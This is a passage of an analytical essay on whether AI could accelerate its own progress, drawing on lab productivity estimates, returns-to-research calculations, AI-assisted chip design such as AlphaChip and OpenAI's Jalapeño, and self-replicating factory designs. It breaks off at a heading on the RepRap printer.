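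OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, this would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below a factor of four. The answer is hypothetical, and the true gain is smaller if the last few people on a team add less than the first few.

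The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

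The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the estimate.

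METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If that is right, and Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's growing contribution. The estimates get smaller as they measure progress more directly: eight times as much code, four times as much output by the staff's own estimate, and models that improve about twice as fast. These estimates cover different months and different work, but one would expect such a pattern if AI has sped up some parts of research far more than others.

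## Whether AI research alone could keep accelerating

Estimates differ on whether a leading lab's progress would speed up if it could buy no more chips and had to rely on the software loop. They differ largely because outsiders don't know how fast the labs' algorithms are improving.

### Estimates of r

A fully automated loop speeds up if the returns parameter, r, is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They can use headcount to measure those inputs when staff numbers grow at a steady percentage rate, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate.

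In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, uses an efficiency figure that rises about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.33 times while staff doubled 1.24 times, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates. Two were written for Epoch AI, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied chess programs, and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision and language models. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought based theirs on computer vision.

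| Researchers | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

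At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, where r is 0.4, each doubling of software would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress would soon fade. At the high end, where r is 3.6, each doubling would take about 40 per cent less time than the last. The most precise estimate, for chess, is the least relevant. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1. But it comes from years in which labs were also adding chips, and if those chips contributed to the software gains, r would be lower for a lab that couldn't add any.

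### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more useful for research each new model has to be for the software loop to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculate that the loop sustains its acceleration if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is a little less than a month of progress.

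This threshold rests on two estimates. First, a 1 per cent rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so a full point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. On a fixed stock of chips, all of that must come from better algorithms. Second, algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. That gives a return to research of 1, which means that after algorithms improve by 15 per cent, a lab needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep the same percentage rate of progress. If the better model adds more research effort than that, progress speeds up.

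Each additional point currently raises productivity by roughly 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. An average of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

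Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A twofold gain would bring the average down to about 4 per cent per point. But the average understates recent gains, since the early models gave researchers very little help. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much more the company relies on AI help, but not how much extra research that help produces.

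The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole process of building and running models range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the current 9 per cent would already exceed. For pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, another estimate puts progress at 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. The calibration is therefore more useful for deciding what labs should measure than for judging whether the loop has passed the threshold.

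### Compute for experiments

A lab with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two that a lab uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is well above 1, labour can largely replace compute, for example by designing experiments that need less compute or choosing more carefully which to run. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, however much the lab has of the other. If it is zero, the lab must use the two in fixed proportions, just as a haulage firm needs a driver for each lorry on the road.

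In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used differences in relative prices to try to measure how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research. They got two conflicting results. When they counted all of a lab's research compute, labour and compute were good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model that compute could run, the two were complements, used in nearly fixed proportions. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments are enough to find improvements that work in large models.

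Better algorithms can ease the shortage of compute. If each trial needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many. But this helps less if the lab can trust only full-sized trials, which use all the training compute it has.

As an intermediate case, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then raises progress by 46 per cent instead of 100. If r was estimated from years when labour and compute grew together, it would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to speed up on fixed compute. Of the central estimates in the table, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is higher. The threshold would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

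METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that growth in training compute did not speed up over the same period. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

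Tadepalli objects that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up from about 80 per cent to less than half. Davidson's point is about training compute, while Tadepalli's is about all research compute, so both could be right. But if Tadepalli is right, the speed-up is much weaker evidence about a lab with fixed compute.

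The speed-up may also have been a one-time change in the rate of progress. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, and in both cases the trend was roughly straight before and after. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit a year later. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the scores would keep rising faster and faster, but there are too few models since the change to tell whether they are.

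### Retraining and the size of training runs

If every successor took three months to train, as leading models do now, the software loop could turn only four times a year.

A lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient between one model and the next. The lab could halve the length of the run and still give the successor twice as much effective compute. If research kept pace, successive runs would take 3 months, 1.5 months and about three weeks. Retraining therefore uses up part of each gain, but the loop can still speed up. Improvements to post-training, or to how efficiently a finished model runs, don't require a new pretraining run.

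A harder problem is that many algorithmic gains may depend on large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amount of compute used by leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. If future discoveries are similar, they will help a lab much less when it can't enlarge its training runs.

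Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because labs kept making their runs larger, which gave researchers a reason to look for such methods. With compute fixed, they argue, labs would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but no leading lab has had to try it, and we can't tell from past rates of progress how well it would work.

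### Limits on working in parallel

Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The effect could be severe for AI, because a lab that automates its research may suddenly have thousands of copies of one model.

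The historical estimates of r already include some of this duplication. Labs' human staff also grew quickly and worked in parallel, so any duplication among them reduced the measured r. For a given r, duplication doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down, only how sharply. With an r of 1.2 and no duplication, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. With the same r and a duplication exponent of 0.5, it takes about 6 per cent less.

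This reply assumes that copies of a model duplicate one another's work no more than people do, which may be too optimistic. Copies of one model have the same training and may all try the same things first, while people hired from different universities and companies bring different ideas.

An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that AI research alone could keep accelerating. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on a heavily optimised problem, so they are weak evidence about research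 in general, but they fit a pattern in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain little from further searching.

### Data and narrow gains

Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be progress in data, and Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of it is. Labs have filtered their pretraining text better and paid for large amounts of material for post-training. If good data comes mainly from people, AI that writes better code won't produce much more of it.

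Filtering looks like a one-time gain, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because a lab can remove the bad text only once. Post-training data is different because AI could help design the tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning. By another estimate, most algorithmic progress comes from methods that get more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less. The data bottleneck therefore seems most serious for skills that a computer can't grade, because AI would find it hardest to produce practice material for them.

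The same skills are at risk if the loop improves AI only at tasks resembling its benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI optimise algorithms from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. The software loop requires only the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while AI became extraordinarily good at coding and mathematics but improved only slowly at, say, running a business.

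There are signs of this unevenness. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three of its four measures. The exception was an index built on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress on that index continued along its earlier linear trend.

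Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An AI searching only for better benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples, which would help in every field. But the loop could stall before then if it needs a kind of discovery that AI is poor at making. The weak results on research judgement make this a real possibility.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

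Most estimates of r treat AI labour as a single quantity, so they assume that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research output AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the lab still has to wait for people to do the rest. When AI can take on more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

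To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. With each doubling of the horizon, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half the work, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table.

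Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

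News about the cost of running models therefore matters more than news about time horizons. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the 4.3 months in Tadepalli's calculation, but that strengthens the part of the calculation that was already well above the threshold. Outsiders mostly lack a good measure of how quickly leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli's main estimate is that this cost falls 3.2-fold each year, excluding gains from better hardware, based on the prices of a small set of openly available models answering graduate-level science questions.

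The analysis leaves out compute for experiments, so the true conditions could be harder to meet. It also assumes that some tasks always need people. If AI came to do every task, the capability condition would no longer matter.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss can show

OpenAI has released rare direct evidence about one part of the loop. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. If a text contains "I really like chocolate", the model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities throughout the text, so a lower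 number means better prediction.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), compares 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

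This is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has not run out of improvements, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. The pseudonymous gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a store of unused compute could have taken effect together. On this account, the steep fall is the company catching up, and it should level off once the backlog is gone. If AI is responsible, the fall should continue or steepen without a matching rise in compute.

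Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two explanations. If a model predicts better because it had ten times the compute, the improvement is little evidence of better algorithms. Nobody can calculate r from the published figures, because that also requires the growth in research effort, which the chart does not include.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful, because labs measure it before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149, up from 127. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly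 over that period.

The measurement also has problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the earlier trend but would not by itself explain the recent bend. The sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Because the sample is all code, a lab could also lower its score by training on more code, with less benefit elsewhere. Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists as a drawback that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

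### If the software loop stalls

The evidence leaves a real chance that r is below 1 when compute is fixed. If it is, progress would depend on how fast the stock of chips grows, even if AI did all the research.

The number of AI researchers a lab can run is proportional to its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If r is below 1 and the stock of chips grows steadily, software efficiency eventually grows r ÷ (1 − r) times as fast as the stock of chips. Each doubling of chips then comes with about 2.3 doublings of software efficiency if r is 0.7, or one if r is 0.5.

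Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. With an r of 0.7, software would eventually double every three months. If chip growth slowed to one doubling every two years, software would double only about every ten months. Automated research would still multiply the benefit of each new chip, but the pace of progress would depend on how fast the stock of chips grew. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to speed up the growth of computing power, by designing more powerful chips or by helping to build more chips and the data centres to run them.

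## AI systems that design computer chips

AI systems already contribute to the chip-technology loop by arranging components, rewriting circuits and writing software for chips that companies have manufactured. They have improved the hardware itself only modestly, and turning a finished design into running servers still takes a year or more.

### From an idea to a running server

Architects first decide what the chip should be good at and how data should move between its processing cores and its memory. Engineers then write the logic as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the clock. After layout and checking, the company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

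| Stage | Typical time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic, layout and checking | 18 to 24 months | Most of the work, since it is all digital |
| Manufacture and packaging | About 4 months | Little, unless the factory process changes |
| Testing the first chips and correcting faults | Several months | Finding faults and writing software, but a corrected chip has to go through the factory again |
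| Fitting out a data hall and installing racks | About 5 months, often in parallel | Planning, but not the physical work without robots |

The design time in the table comes from TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, and the manufacturing and fitting-out times are Epoch AI's estimates.

Chip design suits AI because programs can score much of the work automatically. They can measure a circuit's area, estimate its power use and test whether it still works, so an AI system can try thousands of versions and keep the best. AI agents can already take a simple processor through the whole design process. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes how a system from the start-up Verkor.io turned a written specification into a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor barely matches the performance of an old entry-level Intel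 Celeron, so it is a long way from an AI chip.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Placing the large memory blocks on a chip used to take engineers weeks or months. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an automated method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

AlphaChip treats placement as a game. A neural network takes in the list of components and the connections between them, then puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. A simpler method fills in the small logic cells. The layout scores well if its wires are short and uncrowded, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise the score. Google first trained the network on earlier chip designs so that it would not start each new one from scratch.

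The paper reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, performance and area. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs, its own AI chips. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, using 6.2 per cent less wire than the human designers' layouts. Shorter wires save power and let signals arrive sooner, but a chip's speed doesn't rise in proportion to the wire saved.

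Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of Google's method that the company had not released, then tested the method on public designs. Their paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), found that it generally performed worse than a commercial tool from Cadence. It also performed worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Igor Markov of Synopsys, which makes competing design software, also argued that the evidence contradicted Google's claims.

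Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped before the network had finished learning. These objections are serious, because the method's main idea was to learn from earlier designs. But Google had not released a trained network when the team did its tests, and it stated in the notes to its public code that training from scratch could match the published results on a test design. *Nature* investigated Google's original paper and let it stand, and in 2024 published an addendum with more detail about the method.

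Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works on TPUs, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives, since outsiders can't run competing tools on Google's confidential designs. If Google is right, AI has sped up and improved one of many steps in the loop, but if the critics are right, AlphaChip added little because ordinary software already offered much the same gain.

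### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go back to the models as starting points. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues report gains in data-centre scheduling, training code and chip circuits.

Scheduling is a problem because computing jobs need different mixtures of processor time and memory, so a machine that runs out of one can leave the other idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google could use the rule immediately on machines it already owned. The saving is valuable at Google's scale, but it happens only once. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and a stock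 growing at that rate increases by 0.7 per cent in about two days.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent. This cut total training time by only 1 per cent, because that code accounted for about a twentieth of that time.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues add that the design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently. AlphaEvolve improved a circuit that experts had already optimised, but the finished chip would probably have been just as good without it.

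### What AI did for OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, designed with Broadcom to run finished models. It isn't designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said its own models had helped the project go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. That looks about a year faster than the usual 18 to 24 months.

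Much of the difference comes from when the count starts. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, and OpenAI already had an architecture concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, also mentions a count of 19 months. The usual figure includes architecture, so 16 months is a fairer comparison, and it reduces the saving to between two and eight months. AI explains only part of that saving, because the companies also attribute the speed to Broadcom's experience and to close collaboration between their engineers.

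*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises a more modest account of AI's part from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Engineers optimised components and then gave them to the models, which used a lot of compute to search for better versions. This made the components significantly smaller and took weeks off the schedule.

At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers reported a 56 per cent improvement over a human baseline for one multiplication circuit. But the whole matrix unit, which does most of a model's arithmetic, became only 10 per cent smaller. Shan and colleagues add that another group of processing units shrank by 8 per cent. If the matrix units had taken up half the chip, the 10 per cent reduction would have freed 5 per cent of its area.

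AI also shortened the cycle of changing the design, measuring the result and checking it, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The team could make major changes until the day it froze the RTL. AI models change quickly, so a chip that engineers can revise late is more likely to suit the models it will run.

Some of the largest measured gains came from improving the software that runs on a chip after the chip was made. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Within two months, the team also had three openly available models running well. Shan and colleagues saw the amount of work the chip could do more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. None of these improvements had to wait for a new chip to be manufactured, so this part of chip development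 can move almost as fast as the software loop.

In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as systems using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Changes of a few per cent in area can't explain most of that difference. Jalapeño uses newer memory than Blackwell, and its architecture moves less data. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the proper comparison, and find that Jalapeño does more work per watt than Rubin but about the same per dollar. They watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but had not yet seen results for the long, many-step jobs that agents do.

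OpenAI has since extended the approach beyond its own chip. In November 2026, it described using its models to improve AMD hardware, optimise small processor cores and design a core from a specification. A company that sells design help to other chip makers could spread the gains from AI well beyond one lab.

### Ricursive Intelligence's plan

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. The company plans to start by speeding up the work of existing chip designers. It then wants to design whole chips for customers without a chip team, and eventually to design chips for its own models.

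Investors put $300 million into Ricursive in January 2026, valuing it at $4 billion. By then the company had not announced a manufactured chip of its own design, or a model that had improved because of one. The best evidence for its plan was its founders' work on AlphaChip, which covers only one step of the first stage. To show that the loop works, Ricursive would have to measure how much its AI improved on the new chips, and then how much that AI improved the next design.

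### How much time faster design can save

Jalapeño's schedule shows how long the loop takes even when design goes unusually fast.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the chip team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes tests of the first samples, with a revised version in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centres |
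| End of 2027 | Most of the planned chips leave production |

The whole schedule takes about 41 months, roughly 16 before tape-out and 25 after it. If AI had halved the design time, the total would have fallen by about a fifth, to 33 months. If the design had taken no time, most of the chips would still have arrived 25 months after the project began.

Making and packaging a chip takes about four months, so the factory's process accounts for only part of the 25 months. OpenAI also has to test the samples, correct the design, prepare the software and wait for production to grow. AI can speed up some of this, but the factory has to make new chips after each correction that changes the circuits, as it did for the revised Jalapeño, which does about 25 per cent more work per watt.

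Companies partly get around the delay by overlapping generations. OpenAI was well into developing its second chip, and had begun planning a third, before it put the first into service. Faster design can therefore let companies release new chips more often, even if each one takes just as long to manufacture. But overlapping also weakens the feedback, because AI running on the first chip will arrive too late to help with most of the second chip's design, and much of its benefit will go to the third instead.

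### More work per chip and more chips

A lab's computing power is the number of its chips multiplied by the work each one does. A better design raises only the work per chip, and only for chips made after the change. Suppose a lab has a million chips and buys another 500,000 that each do 1.7 times as much work. It then has the equivalent of 1.85 million old chips, compared with 1.5 million if it had bought the old design. The new chips are 70 per cent better, but the lab has only 23 per cent more computing power than it would have had with the old design. The gain approaches 70 per cent only as new chips replace the old ones.

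The value of an efficient chip also depends on what is scarce. Jalapeño's rated power is 700 watts, half that of the Nvidia chip OpenAI compared it with on two large models. It did 1.5 to 1.7 times as much work per watt on those models, so each Jalapeño did only about 0.8 times as much work as each Nvidia chip. A lab that can't get more electricity gains a lot by choosing Jalapeño, but a lab that has the electricity and can get only a fixed number of finished chips is better off with Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is currently limited by data-centre power, not by its budget, which explains why it designed the chip for work per watt.

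Each gain in chip efficiency needs a new idea, and engineers will eventually approach physical limits. A manufacturer can double the number of chips without changing the design, but it needs twice as many wafers, memory stacks and packages, and the lab needs data-centre space and power for the extra chips.

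## What a self-replicating data centre would have to make

A company that wants twice as many chips needs more wafers, lithography machines, transformers and buildings, each of which depends on a different set of factories. For AI to take over production, machines would have to make all of these things, as well as the equipment used to make them. Altman wrote of data centres building other data centres "in some sense". That phrase has to be read broadly, because a data centre contains computers but no equipment for smelting steel or printing circuits.

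The same is true of robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself. A set of factories might do so together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. For industry, self-replication means that a network of mines, factories, power plants and data centres makes every machine in the network, without human labour or outside supplies. The data centres run the AI that directs everything else.

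### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a logical design for a machine that copies itself. It has four components:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a coded description of it
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which switches the other two on and off in the right order
- a stored description of the constructor, copier and controller.

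The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor follow one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and gives them the other copy. The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can repeat the process.

A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and von Neumann's design uses that description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the description never has to describe itself. This answers a common objection, discussed in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), that the description is part of the machine and so would need its own description, and so on for ever.

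In an industrial network, the constructor would be the mines, factories and building robots. The stored description would include the design of every machine, the settings for every manufacturing process, and the AI models. The controller would be the AI systems that schedule the work and start up each new site. The copier would be by far the easiest part, since any computer can copy a file.

Von Neumann added that the machine could also make another product in each cycle if its description included that product. In a self-replicating data centre, the other product would be computing power beyond what the network needs to run itself, which is the reason for building the network.

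Von Neumann simplified the problem by having his machine float among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts and by ignoring how it gets energy. A real network has to make its parts from ore and generate its own power.

### Closure

Closure is the share of a production system's parts, energy and know-how that it can make for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three types. A system has matter closure if it can make all its own materials and parts, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control every process itself. A factory's information closure is incomplete if people have to supervise it from outside, or if it depends on skills that technicians have learned but nobody has written down.

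A network also has to make enough of each product in time. If it needs ten transformers a year and can make only one, it can't replicate on schedule, even if it can make every kind of product it needs.

Every machine needs other machines to make it, but Freitas and Gilbreath explain that the list of parts is finite if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a factory has 1,000 kinds of parts and the average is 0.5, the tools for making them add 500 new kinds, the tools for making those add 250, and the total approaches 2,000. With an average of 0.9 the total approaches 10,000, and with an average of 1 or more it grows without limit.

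The world economy already has closure, because existing machines, with people's help, make every new machine. Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows how small a network of machines could be and still do this. It is also an open question whether such a network could do it without people.

### NASA's lunar factory

A ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, included a detailed design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A 100-tonne "seed" would land, spend a year unpacking itself, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would extract the useful elements. Other machines would turn these into metal, basalt and electronic parts and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells.

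The team assumed the one-year replication time rather than deriving it. It chose a mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon. Its estimates for the parts of the seed added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the chosen mass was at least plausible.

Energy closure was less certain. Estimates of the power the seed would need ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mainly because the team didn't know how much the chemical plant would use. Each year, the seed was to make solar cells with a total capacity of 1.7 megawatts. That would be more than enough for a copy at the low estimate, but only about a seventh of what it would need at the high one.

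The team also calculated that the factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to get 90 per cent of the materials it needed. The last few per cent were much harder to get because they included rare elements. Getting all of the materials would take 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery if the factory used the same mixture of 84 elements that American industry used.

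The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamins". Here they would likely include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to send by rocket. Earlier studies had estimated that space factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, but those factories made other products rather than copies of themselves.

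This plan suits a lunar factory much better than a data centre, because electronics make up most of a data centre's value. The NASA design set aside about three tonnes for equipment to make electronics. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the whole 100-tonne seed, and a modern fab needs many other kinds of machine. The study is a good argument that self-replication is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence that a compact system could make modern AI chips.

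### The RepRap printer

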